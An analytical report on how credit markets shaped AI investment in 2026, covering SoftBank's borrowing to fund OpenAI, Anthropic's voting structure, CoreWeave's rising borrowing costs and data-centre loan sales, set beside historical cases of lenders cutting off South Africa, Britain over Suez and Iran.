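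A bank can affect a developer it has never lent to if one of the developer's shareholders borrows to invest. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns about 13% of it, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). SoftBank paid for its latest $30 billion of shares in three equal instalments, in April, July and October 2026. The $30 billion is two-thirds of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year.

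SoftBank borrowed heavily while it was making these payments. It drew $30 billion from a bridge loan and repaid it by mid-September, after raising longer-term money. That month it also took out a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It funded the October instalment with bonds it had sold abroad. The Straits Times' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son’s all-in AI bet* (2026) reports that SoftBank paid up to 9.75% on its September bonds, while Alphabet paid 5.2% on bonds sold a month earlier. At the top rate, a $10 billion instalment costs SoftBank $975 million a year in interest.

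Lenders were more cautious about a $10 billion loan tied to the value of SoftBank's OpenAI shares. An early version stalled, and SoftBank reopened talks in July by offering a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The final loan is backed by that guarantee and some cash collateral. SoftBank did not pledge its OpenAI shares, but if their value falls far enough, it may have to put up more collateral or repay early.

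Under that condition, if investors decided that OpenAI was worth much less, SoftBank might have to give its banks cash that it could otherwise have put into OpenAI's next funding round. OpenAI would then need to find other buyers for shares that had just lost value. If it accepted a lower price, the loan would move even closer to its trigger.

SoftBank had a fair amount of room under its own debt limit. At the end of September, its debt was 15.9% of the value of its holdings by its own adjusted measure, and its policy is to stay below 25% in normal times. With the same debt, it would reach that limit if its holdings lost about 36% of their value. It also reported $32 billion of available money, though this includes investments and unused credit lines.

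If the banks had refused to lend, SoftBank could have sold other holdings, as it had done with its Nvidia and T-Mobile shares. Alex Clavel, who runs the company that manages SoftBank's Vision Funds, told Reuters that SoftBank had borrowed largely to avoid selling assets it expected to rise in value. So SoftBank would have given up some possible gains, and OpenAI might still have received its money on time. Even if OpenAI had lost the whole $30 billion, it would have had around $80 billion after the October instalment was due.

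Now that SoftBank has paid all three instalments, its banks can affect only what it invests next. SoftBank was reportedly among the investors expected to join OpenAI's $20 billion round. It has also looked for money beyond the banks. Freedom Bunker's *Masa Passes The Hat* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary, relays a Financial Times report that SoftBank sought up to $100 billion from Gulf investors in October for a new investment vehicle. That same week, OpenAI was offering shares to funds from the United Arab Emirates.

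### Why a low share price makes debt more expensive

Shareholders bear losses before lenders do, so lenders feel safer when a company's shares are worth a lot and it can easily sell more. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and owes $20 billion, so its shares are worth $80 billion. It could lose 80% of its value before the lenders lost anything. It could also raise another $10 billion by selling new investors 11% of the company.

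Suppose investors then decide the developer is worth only $50 billion. Its shares are now worth $30 billion, and raising $10 billion would mean selling 25% of the company. The existing owners may prefer to borrow the money instead. That would bring the debt to $30 billion against assets of $60 billion, including the new cash. A 50% loss would then wipe out the equity that protects the lenders, who would probably ask for a higher interest rate.

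SoftBank's shares fell 38% after reaching a record high in June, and over the same period the cost of insuring its debt against default rose 24%. Its heavy borrowing may have contributed to both changes.

A closed market for new listings has a similar effect, because lenders often count on a future share sale to strengthen an unprofitable company. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is already expensive for it. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion. Banks that lend to OpenAI's landlords have to consider whether it can pay rent many years from now, so a failed share sale could make them more cautious long before OpenAI ran out of cash.

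New listings had slowed since the summer, but Anthropic still sold its shares for $83 each, above the original range of $70 to $78. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy about 28% of the shares on offer. These funds buy whatever is in their index, so they can't turn down a company over its spending or its approach to safety.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited concerns about AI safety to explain the company's decision to delay its listing, whereas TechCentral.ie attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing. OpenAI announced the delay before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the sale itself cannot have caused it, though OpenAI may have expected to compete with Anthropic for the same investors.

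### What investors can ask for

An investor who pays in instalments can make each payment depend on something the company does. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic includes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to capefearadvisors. The facility is a loan, but a share purchase could carry the same condition. This condition encourages expansion, since Anthropic can borrow more as it receives more computing power.

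Many of Anthropic's large investors also profit from the business its expansion brings them. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more and Google has committed up to $40 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with each of them. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Microsoft also bought shares in the November private sale. These companies would lose business if Anthropic built more slowly, so they have little reason to demand a slowdown.

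Investors who wanted Anthropic to slow down could not force it to by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, controlled by its seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. thezvi notes that this percentage stays the same however many new shares the company sells. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that the founders lose their voting control only if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days, and then only after a further 450-day transition.

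Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created to help balance profit against its public mission. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove most of the board, so in principle they could replace directors who ignored safety. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, though, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic set these terms itself, and they protect its managers both from shareholders who want faster growth and from those who want more caution.

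An outside investor could attach a safety condition to a share purchase. For example, the investor could pay half the money at once and the rest only after independent testers had examined the developer's next model. Anthropic could easily turn down such an offer after its listing. OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse in the autumn of 2026, when it was struggling to raise $20 billion. But in TechCentral.ie's report, OpenAI's investors and other critics complained about its valuation, its spending commitments and the way it presented its revenue.

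## What did the credit pullback of autumn 2026 change?

The doubts that delayed OpenAI's share sale also spread to the debt markets that autumn. Neoclouds and data-centre developers had to pay much more to borrow, while the largest cloud companies paid only slightly more. But as of early December, the best-documented construction delays had started because of problems with power or permits, not because a lender had refused financing.

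### From September to December

In September the neocloud Nebius was considering selling high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. It dropped the idea in October, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), and in the same month it took out a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. Nebius can spend the loan on data centres and chips, so it still seems to have money to build. The size of the planned bond sale is not public, so Nebius may have less than it wanted.

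CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in mid-October. Investors had bought some of them in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By 14 October they were worth 75 cents on the dollar, and a buyer at that price would earn about 15% a year if CoreWeave repaid in full. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) argues that bondholders saw trouble coming before shareholders did, because the shares fell another 48% over the following weeks. But the shares had already dropped 23.6% in the week of the bond sell-off, according to Financial Times figures relayed by 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. Other companies postponed or suspended plans to list their shares, including SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate, and Firmus Grid, an Australian company backed by Nvidia.

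A broader fall followed on 5 November, just after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value that day and entered a correction, usually a drop of at least 10% from a recent high. The data-centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14%.

Four days later, Reuters reported that some banks had become reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from companies such as Anthropic and Google. Two of its sources said the change had happened within days. They did not name the banks, so it is hard to tell how many had changed their minds or how much money they had withheld. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, said that debt investors' "books have become full" and that they were considering whether they had lent all they would that year.

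CoreWeave's debt came under the most pressure in late November. The price of insuring it against default rose by a record amount on 25 November, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia had unsettled investors that month, although he soon returned. New US restrictions on chip sales had also put some Asian loans on hold, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from doubts about CoreWeave itself.

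Prices partly recovered in the first days of December. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds rose to 79.25 cents on the dollar from a low of 71.75 cents the week before, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But investors were still nervous. On 3 December, reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets sent South Korea's main share index down about 5%, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a German market report. *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), an earlier report from the same outlet, gives prices for early November, and *KI-Schulden* (2026) gives them for 25 November.

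| Date in 2026 | Yield on CoreWeave's bonds | Yearly cost of insuring its debt, in basis points | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 9.675% | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October | About 15% | 1,130 | Protos |
| 5–6 November | Over 16% | 1,289, then about 1,155 | *CoreWeave Anleihe* |
| 25 November | About 18% | 1,314 | The Business Times; *KI-Schulden* |
| 1 December | 16.2% | About 1,167 | *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* |

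The yields for June to early November are for bonds due in 2032, and the last two are for bonds due in 2031.

### Which borrowers had to pay more?

Reuters measured how far spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 had widened over three months. CNA carried the results on 2 December. The figures for groups of bonds are medians.

| Borrower | Increase in spread, in basis points |
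|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Major cloud companies | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl, a data centre leased to Amazon | 61 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Helios, a campus leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 557 |

The tenant seems to explain much of the difference between projects. Black Pearl and Helios both depend on rent from a data centre, but investors were much less worried about rent from Black Pearl's tenant, Amazon, than from Helios's tenant, CoreWeave. Although Oracle is a cloud company, its spread widened more than the typical data-centre project's because its debts are so large compared with the cash it generates.

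The median increase for data-centre projects was large by bond-market standards, but it would not have made most of them impossible to finance. The $10 billion project in the earlier example could borrow $8.5 billion over ten years at 6%. If its interest rate rose by 1.18 percentage points and the lender kept its other terms, it could borrow about $8.0 billion, and the owners would have to put in roughly $450 million more. If the rate rose by 2.9 points, as the spread did for Helios, the owners' total contribution would reach about $2.6 billion, and some owners would give up. Lenders could also have demanded a higher coverage ratio, which bond spreads do not show.

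Borrowing through asset-backed securities also became more expensive. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the average spread on five-year data-centre securities rated single-A rose from 1.95 percentage points in the first quarter to 2.57 points in the three months to early November. According to Morgan Stanley's figures, overall funding costs for these securities rose by more than one percentage point during the year, so generally higher interest rates probably accounted for part of that increase.

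Sales of American data-centre securities, including those backed by commercial mortgages, were 19.9% lower in the latest three months than a year earlier, but sales for the year so far were up 1.2%. The figures end on 6 November, a day after the Nasdaq's fall, so they exclude nearly all of what followed. They also don't distinguish deals that investors rejected from deals that developers postponed in the hope of a lower rate.

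### What does a 70% chance of default mean?

On 25 November, a credit default swap on $1 million of CoreWeave's debt cost $131,400 a year. Bloomberg calculated from the swaps' price that CoreWeave had a more than 70% chance of defaulting within five years, and another calculation put the chance at 68%.

Whoever sells this insurance collects a yearly premium and pays the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. If the seller expects to break even, then approximately

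h = s / (1 − R)

P = 1 − e^(−5h)

where s is the yearly premium as a share of the debt insured, R is the share of the debt that lenders recover after a default, h is the yearly rate of default and P is the chance of default within five years. Analysts often assume that lenders recover 40%. CoreWeave's premium of 13.14% then gives a yearly default rate of about 22%, and a 67% chance of default within five years.

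The same premium would imply a 56% chance of default if lenders recovered only 20% of what they were owed, and an 81% chance if they recovered 60%. We can't infer the recovery rate from the price alone, and nobody has much experience of selling a failed neocloud's chips.

The chance of default is also probably lower than the price implies. Sellers of insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect, and they usually charge more when markets are falling. Few people trade these contracts, so a handful of deals can move the price. In late November, when the swaps implied a nearly 60% chance of default over five years, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28% chance of going bankrupt by 2029. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the Polymarket figure covers a shorter period and a company can default without going bankrupt.

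CoreWeave's accounts give lenders good reason to worry. In the third quarter it had operating income of $207 million and net interest costs of $846 million. Over the first nine months of the year its business brought in $5.6 billion of cash, while it spent $23.6 billion on equipment and construction, according to Protos. The Business Times puts capital spending at $30.65 billion, perhaps because it includes equipment CoreWeave had not yet paid for. On either figure, CoreWeave needed a lot of outside money to keep expanding.

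A high swap price makes new unsecured borrowing harder. CoreWeave said in November that it planned to avoid unsecured borrowing through 2027 at the yields investors were demanding.

### Banks put their loans up for sale

In November the Dutch bank ING asked for bids on a dozen data-centre loans totalling about $500 million, and the French bank Société Générale was trying to sell another $300 million. ING's loans included debt of the developers CyrusOne, EdgeConneX and Vantage, and $25 million tied to the New Mexico campus where Oracle plans to serve OpenAI, according to Reuters' *ING puts $500 million of data-center loans up for sale*. Société Générale's loans were for Oracle's sites in Wisconsin and Texas. Bids for ING's loans were due on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the bank found buyers.

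Portfolio's *AI-kockázatkezelés* (2026), a Hungarian account, describes the loan sales mainly as end-of-year portfolio management by the banks rather than a response to a sudden fall in loan quality. The timing partly supports this view, since banks had been selling such loans for months before the election, according to Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, which summarises the Financial Times. Hank Calenti, a strategist at the Japanese bank SMBC, said that ING might be following common practice or might want to sell before restrictions tightened (UA.News' *ING reportedly seeks buyers for $500 mln in data center loans*).

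The prices suggest that buyers were more worried about the New Mexico loan than the Wisconsin and Texas loans. The Wisconsin and Texas loans were quoted at more than 90% of face value, while sellers of the New Mexico debt could expect only about 85%. HSBC had already sold roughly $300 million of the New Mexico loan at a price in the mid-80s, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. At 85 cents on the dollar, it would have lost about $45 million before counting its fees. Banks usually keep construction loans until the building is finished, and some agreements stop them from selling earlier, so HSBC's sale, shortly after Oracle invoked force majeure at the site, suggests the bank was concerned about the project.

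Some banks that wanted to reduce their exposure had few other ways to do it. Portfolio reports that confidentiality clauses often prevent banks from giving outsiders the details of a data-centre loan. Without those details, a bank can't buy a default swap on the loan or pay investors to share its risk.

When a lender sells a loan, the developer keeps the money it borrowed, but the sale could make it harder for the next developer to borrow. A three-year loan that pays 7% a year earns its buyer about 11% a year if it costs 90 cents on the dollar. An investor who can buy that loan has little reason to make a new one at 7% to a similar borrower. The $800 million on offer was too small to set prices for the whole market, though, since the three Oracle projects alone had borrowed more than $56 billion for construction.

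### Who could still borrow?

Hyperscalers were still selling more bonds than analysts had expected. They had already sold $46 billion more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for 2026 when the bank raised its 2027 forecast from $420 billion to $440 billion. Much of this borrowing took place before the sell-off, so the year's total can't show that the market stayed open. Better evidence comes from the period around the sell-off, between 29 October and about 7 November, when companies sold five AI-related bonds worth $67 billion in total, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe*.

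Borrowers with strong collateral could also raise money after Reuters' report of 9 November. SpaceX financed its chips later that month, and CoreWeave sold its loan backed by a Meta contract in early December. At about the same time, the developer AtlasEdge borrowed €150 million from three European banks, KfW, Rabobank and UniCredit, for data centres in Vienna (Castillo (2026), in *AtlasEdge seals €150m financing for Vienna data centre projects*). That loan is tiny compared with the cost of an American AI campus, but it shows that some banks were still lending for data-centre projects.

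Deals could also proceed without individual banks that refused to lend. Several large lenders withdrew from the $63 billion deal for Anthropic's chips because they thought it exposed them too much to one company, according to Portfolio, but the deal still went through.

### Did construction slow?

Many American data centres were already late or in trouble before the credit markets turned. A regulatory data company counted at least 47 large projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to a Financial Times report of 18 October that 정 cites. The count doesn't show how many of these setbacks were due to a lack of money. 정 attributes them to power shortages, slow permits and the growing burden of raising money.

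Local opposition also delayed projects. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion met opposition in the first quarter of 2026, and that opponents blocked or delayed another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second. Goldman Sachs expected only about 60% of the capacity planned for the following year to open on time, and about 50% of that planned for the year after. Many late data centres in 2027 would therefore have been late even without the credit pullback.

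The individual cases that mention financing show several ways in which credit and construction problems can be connected.

| Project or borrower | What happened | Where the problem started | What lenders did | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico campus, 2.45 gigawatts | Oracle warned of possible delay in September but kept its opening date | Air and pipeline permits, and power | Had already committed $18 billion; some later sold at a loss | The Straits Times; 정 |
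| Edged Compute, Chicago | Opening slipped into 2028 | Power transmission | S&P cut the rating on the project's bonds | CNA |
| Nscale, West Virginia | Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract if money or delivery comes too late | Construction money not yet secured | Had not yet provided the money | 정 |
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | A $6.6 billion loan was delayed | New US chip restrictions | Some waited for legal answers | The Straits Times |

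In New Mexico and Chicago, the lenders were reacting to problems that had already arisen with the sites. The banks that sold their shares of the New Mexico loan lost money, but the developer still had its financing, and easier credit would not have helped it get the missing permits. In Chicago, a lower rating could make future borrowing more expensive for Edged Compute, which could add a financing problem to a delay that began with a power line.

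New US rules delayed the Malaysian loan. The borrower, Bridge Data Centres, has customers including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In November the US government announced that companies in several countries, including Malaysia, would need a licence to buy advanced AI chips from American manufacturers. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that one bank also turned down a $372 million loan for another Malaysian project, by the developer Digital Halo. The banks might have lent to both companies if the rules had stayed the same. Data centres that already rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a separate licence, so some of these loans could be in doubt until February 2027.

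Nscale, a British company, has the project that a lack of credit seems most likely to stop. In October its contract was at risk but not lost, and the company could still find the money. It would also have to deliver on time, which depends on more than its lenders.

These causes are hard to separate because banks consider them together. Karen Fang, who runs infrastructure financing at Bank of America, told Reuters that she looks mainly at whether a project is ready to go ahead and whether it is creditworthy. A project without a permit may therefore also lack a loan, so it could appear as a permit failure in one count and a financing failure in another. The clearest sign of a credit problem would be a developer who could not borrow for a site that had power, permits and a tenant.

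### When would the effects appear?

CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose, but its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said he saw no material risk to its data centre plans for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. He expected the parent company to need less than $5 billion of new money to serve existing contracts. CoreWeave could draw about $5 billion from loans it had already arranged and expected to receive $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within weeks. Those customers would take on some of the risk that buyers of its unsecured bonds would no longer accept at a rate CoreWeave could afford.

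Agrawal had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, and his estimate assumed that CoreWeave would sign no new contracts. More expensive credit could therefore limit how much CoreWeave builds beyond its existing contracts, even if it disrupts none of them. He also said that CoreWeave was renting out its older chips for 30% to 50% more than under their original contracts. If those rents last, the company could afford higher interest, and a shortage of new capacity would help keep rents high.

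Any spending cuts by the hyperscalers, the largest buyers, will also take time to show up. They gave their October spending guidance before the November sell-off, so it doesn't reflect their response. Their results in early 2027 will show whether they have changed their plans, though a company might cut spending because of weak demand or late power connections rather than tighter credit. Chip orders would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

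Projects that developers abandoned before announcing them will be even harder to count. A small company that approached several banks in November and gave up would leave no empty building and perhaps no public record. Some of those developers may only have postponed their plans until January, since Poggi was describing how much investors were prepared to lend in 2026.

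## What happened when lenders cut off governments?

In the autumn of 2026 lenders charged many AI companies more to borrow but seldom refused to lend to them. American banks did cut off South Africa in August 1985, when they stopped renewing its loans. By the start of September its government had frozen repayment of most of its short-term foreign debt. Western campaigners had long urged banks to stop lending to that government, which enforced apartheid, a system of racial segregation that denied the black majority the vote.

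The banks plainly had the power to cause a financial crisis. It is less clear whether they acted because of the campaigners, or how much the crisis contributed to the end of apartheid.

### Why so much debt fell due at once

South Africa's foreign debt grew from $16.9 billion in 1980 to $23.5 billion in 1985. More dangerously, the share due within a year rose from 49% to 72%, as Hirsch (1989) shows in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*.

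Banks preferred to make short loans to South Africa because Mexico's default in 1982 had frightened them and they were unsure of South Africa's political future. American banks also liked lending to South African banks for a few months at a time because nobody disclosed those loans publicly, so campaigners could not see them. South African banks were glad to borrow this way because they could borrow cheaply in New York and lend for longer at home, where the central bank had pushed the prime lending rate to 25% in August 1984, far above American rates.

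Borrowing dollars to lend in rand worked only while the rand held its value and foreign banks kept renewing their loans. Suppose a South African bank borrows $1 million for a year at 10% when a rand is worth $0.70. It converts the money into 1.43 million rand, lends it at 25% and gets back 1.79 million. At the same exchange rate, repaying the dollars costs 1.57 million rand, and the bank makes more than 200,000 rand. If the rand has fallen to $0.50, repaying them costs 2.2 million rand, and the bank loses more than 400,000.

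The rand did fall, along with the price of gold, South Africa's main export. Between 1980 and 1985 the country's foreign debt grew by about 39% in dollars but nearly quintupled in rand. The central bank had not kept track of when the loans fell due. Citibank warned in March 1985 that it was hard to see how South Africa could refinance on the scale it needed.

South Africa's problem was liquidity. It could probably have repaid all its debts eventually, but not within a year. The governor of its central bank, Gerhard de Kock, denied that it had borrowed too much, according to Euromoney's *Backs to the wall in Pretoria*. Some foreign bankers agreed. GAO's *South Africa Debt Rescheduling and Potential for Financial Sanctions* (1990) reports that they told the US Congress's auditors the country was "underborrowed" for an economy of its size.

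### How other banks followed Chase

Protests had spread through South Africa's black townships since September 1984, and on 20 July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency in parts of the country. On 31 July, Chase Manhattan executives Willard Butcher and Thomas Labrecque decided that the bank would demand repayment of its South African loans as they came due, according to Stemmet and Barnard in *PW Botha's Rubicon Speech of 15 August 1985*.

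Stemmet and Barnard say Chase made its formal announcement after a notorious speech by South Africa's president, P. W. Botha, on 15 August. But the news was already out by 3 August, when a wire report in The Press, *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985), described companies rushing to buy dollars and the rand losing 11.5% of its value within hours. Botha's speech therefore made the crisis worse but did not start it.

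Another American bank, Security Pacific, copied Chase the next day, and others followed during August. British banks began to hold back new credit in the middle of the month, and German and Swiss banks soon refused to fill the gap. Japanese banks took over some of the short-term loans, but foreign banks still withdrew $400 million that month.

Banks left roughly in order of the length of their loans, shortest first. Hirsch reports that 85% of American loans to South Africa were short-term, compared with about 57% of British loans and 31% of German ones. A bank that has made a five-year loan cannot join a run, even if it is worried.

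Banks also had reason to fear that other banks would demand repayment first. South Africa had about $12 billion of debt due within a year, more than its foreign reserves, its gold and that year's trade surplus combined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Suspends Debt Repayments*. A borrower that has $3 billion in cash and owes $1 billion to each of ten banks can repay any one of them, but if all ten ask for their money, only the first three can be paid in full. So a bank that expects the others to demand repayment should try to do so before them, even if it thinks the borrower is basically sound.

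Botha could have calmed the lenders with his speech of 15 August, in which his foreign minister had told Western diplomats to expect major reforms. Instead Botha rejected majority rule, refused to free the imprisoned black leader Nelson Mandela unconditionally, and warned foreigners not to push South Africa too far. The rand fell another 20% the next morning. It reached a record low of $0.35 on 27 August, when the government closed the stock and currency markets. De Kock flew to London, New York and Washington to ask for help but did not get it.

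### How the debt standstill worked

On 1 September South Africa suspended repayment of principal on about $10 billion of its short-term debt, a sum that eventually grew to about $14 billion. Hoping to keep some credit flowing, it continued to pay interest and to repay trade credits (which finance imports and exports), loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and loans the government had guaranteed.

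The government also made it expensive for investors to leave. Foreigners who sold South African assets now received a separate currency, the financial rand, which at times traded more than 40% below the ordinary rand.

So banks that had refused to lend for another few months ended up lending for years. Fritz Leutwiler, a former head of Switzerland's central bank, mediated between South Africa and a committee representing 233 creditor banks. In February 1986 the banks accepted a first agreement, although Bishop Desmond Tutu and two other churchmen had appealed to them not to deal with the government (Los Angeles Times, *S. Africa, Banks Agree on Interim Plan to End Debt Payment Freeze*). Two more agreements followed.

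| Agreement | Period covered | Principal to be repaid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 1986 to June 1987 | About $0.5 billion | GAO |
| Second | July 1987 to June 1990 | About $1.3 billion | GAO |
| Third | July 1990 to December 1993 | About $1.5 billion | GAO |

These payments totaled $3.3 billion over nearly eight years, less than a quarter of the frozen debt. In return, the banks could charge up to one percentage point more interest, or at most $140 million a year on $14 billion.

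The second deal also let banks swap frozen debt for ten-year "exit loans". A bank that did so had to wait five years for its first repayment, but it ranked ahead of lenders whose debt stayed frozen. It could also leave the negotiations and the protests that came with them. Banks converted more than $4 billion this way.

By then American law banned new loans to South Africa but did not stop banks from leaving old loans frozen. John Lind, a critic of the 1987 deal, argued that it amounted to a three-year rollover under another name (<!-- -->Multinational Monitor (1988)).

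The banks had few ways to force better terms. According to GAO, they would have had to sue over each loan separately, and could have seized only property in their own countries, such as a visiting airliner. Their main leverage was that South Africa hoped to borrow from them again.

### Where else could South Africa borrow?

South Africa never lost access to foreign money completely. Trade credits still financed most of its $10 billion to $12 billion of yearly trade. The banks did not use their most powerful option, which was to cut the country off from the world's trade and payment systems. The head of its finance ministry said that doing so would put South Africa "on a barter system overnight".

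Swiss and German banks lent discreetly, sometimes with gold as collateral. Lenders also renewed about $1.6 billion of loans that the freeze did not cover. Canada's Toronto Dominion offered two South African banks up to $24 million at a higher rate than before, until campaigners leaked the documents and the bank cut its ties with South Africa.

These sums were too small to replace the lost funding. From 1986, financial publications recorded no public loans or bonds for South African borrowers. To earn dollars for repayments, the country had to export more than it imported, so it had to raise interest rates and slow the economy whenever growth began to increase imports. New international funding returned only in about 1990, when the country attracted just over $1 billion, according to Euromoney's *The great trek back to market* (1991).

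### Protest or fear of not being repaid?

The journalist Anthony Sampson, quoted by Stemmet and Barnard, wrote that leaving may well have been in the banks' commercial interest, but "it was the hassle, more than the numbers, which forced their decisions." The hassle came from campaigning by churches, foundations and shareholder groups. GAO also states that American banks refused credit because of political pressure.

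Others put the risk of losing money first. Chase decided that doing business with South Africa had become too risky, according to a historical account in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Barclays National, the country's largest bank, said lenders were demanding repayment because of the unrest (Papers Past's *Banks squeeze South Africa*). In August 1985, the banks cited both the worsening unrest and political pressure at home, according to the Los Angeles Times.

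Hirsch thinks the banks were mainly worried about getting their money back, but he takes American banks leaving first as a sign that politics also played a part. American banks had the shortest loans, which weakens that evidence because they could leave first whatever their reasons. But they had chosen short loans partly because of the protests.

Chase's later conduct does not look like a moral boycott. In the spring of 1986 Richard Knight of the American Committee on Africa, an anti-apartheid group, pointed out that Chase and Citibank had not ruled out lending new money (<!-- -->Multinational Monitor (1986)). A bank that objected to apartheid on principle would probably have ruled it out. But a bank might have kept its options open just as readily whether it feared a loss or wanted to escape the protests.

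Economic and political motives were also hard to separate in a banker's own mind. In *If You Ask Me*, the head of Citibank discussed an earlier decision to stop lending to the South African government. He had described the decision as purely economic, and he explained that the bank considered politics when judging whether a borrower was a good risk. Protests, for example, could lead to sanctions, which could leave South Africa unable to repay. Fildes (1985), in *In South Africa, political change is now the price of credit*, made a similar point about bankers who called for reform: "they are not talking politics: they are talking money."

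Politics explains which banks stayed away better than it explains which banks joined the run. After the freeze, American and British banks got their money back soonest, while German banks did not reduce their lending overall. Chris Stals, a South African finance official, attributed such differences to the political pressure in each country. If banks had considered only risk, German and American banks should have judged the same borrower in much the same way.

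### What did the crisis do to apartheid?

The South African government made concessions and then took them back. Business groups responded to the crisis by proposing unusually bold reforms, and in January 1986 the government promised several reforms of its own. It lifted the state of emergency shortly before the last round of debt talks that March. Soon after the banks agreed to terms, it imposed a harsher state of emergency that covered more of the country.

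The banks had never said exactly what they wanted. According to Hirsch, they asked for reforms that would satisfy Western public opinion and get the lobby groups to leave them alone. The new state of emergency partly achieved this without any reform, by suppressing protests and keeping them off foreign television. In March 1987 the banks apparently made no political demands and gave South Africa very lenient terms.

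Hirsch still believed that the shortage of credit put real pressure on the government. The government hoped to soften black political demands by improving living conditions. That would have required economic growth of well over 3% a year, but the central bank had to rein in the economy long before growth reached that rate. Hirsch argued that economic weakness was more likely than growth to push the state into serious reform, but he was writing in 1989, before anyone knew how apartheid would end.

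Giliomee (2008), in *Great expectations*, gives more weight to security and the Cold War. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union backed the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and Cuban troops were stationed in nearby Angola, so the South African government would have found it very hard to justify negotiations to its white voters. The ANC also wanted to weaken the state further before negotiating. Giliomee writes that the ruling party's leaders began to consider negotiations only towards the end of the decade, when they had largely crushed the uprising.

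The timing also counts against repayment pressure as the immediate cause. In October 1989 the banks agreed to the third deal, which spread the payments over three and a half years. American church groups had wanted about the same amount repaid in one year, to keep pressure on the new president, F. W. de Klerk. He freed Mandela four months later anyway. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen, and South Africa had gone more than four years with hardly any new foreign loans.

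Sanctions make it even harder to measure how much the banks contributed to ending apartheid. In 1986 Congress banned new American lending and investment, so many banks were then obeying a law as well as protecting themselves. The crisis probably added to the pressure for change, but nothing suggests that it could have ended apartheid without the uprising and the end of the Cold War.

### Suez in 1956

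The United States had a much clearer demand when it withheld money from Britain. In the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal, and President Eisenhower wanted them to leave.

Britain had no large loan to renew, but it had promised to keep the pound at $2.80. When investors sold pounds, it had to buy them with its dollar reserves. By the end of November the reserves had fallen below $2 billion, which the British Treasury regarded as the safe minimum. Britain could ask the IMF for help, but the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, would not support a loan until Britain agreed to withdraw from Suez. No private lender could have supplied enough dollars in time.

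Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion of credit. The United States had also held back emergency oil supplies, so its pressure was not only financial. France was under less financial pressure because it had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion.

### Iran in 1979

Iran had money to pay its lenders when Chase declared it in default. On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. Ten days later Iran said it would withdraw its deposits from American banks, and President Carter froze them the same day.

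Iran owed an interest payment of just over $4 million on 15 November, on a $500 million loan from 11 banks. *Why did Chase move so fast?* (Field and Adam, 1980) reports that Iran's central bank had told Chase ten days earlier to make the payment from Iran's account there. Carter's freeze blocked it. Chase, which administered the loan for the other banks, told them that a default had occurred and asked them to vote on whether to demand full repayment. Some of the non-American banks complained that Chase had not told them why the money had not arrived.

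The message reached London overnight, and one banker there said he had about an hour to answer. Chase replied, "Every bank had as much time as it liked to respond." Seven of the 11 banks were American, and the decision needed only a majority. On 19 November Chase demanded the whole loan back. It later called Iran's payment instructions "irrelevant", because the loan agreement defined a missed payment as a default whatever the cause.

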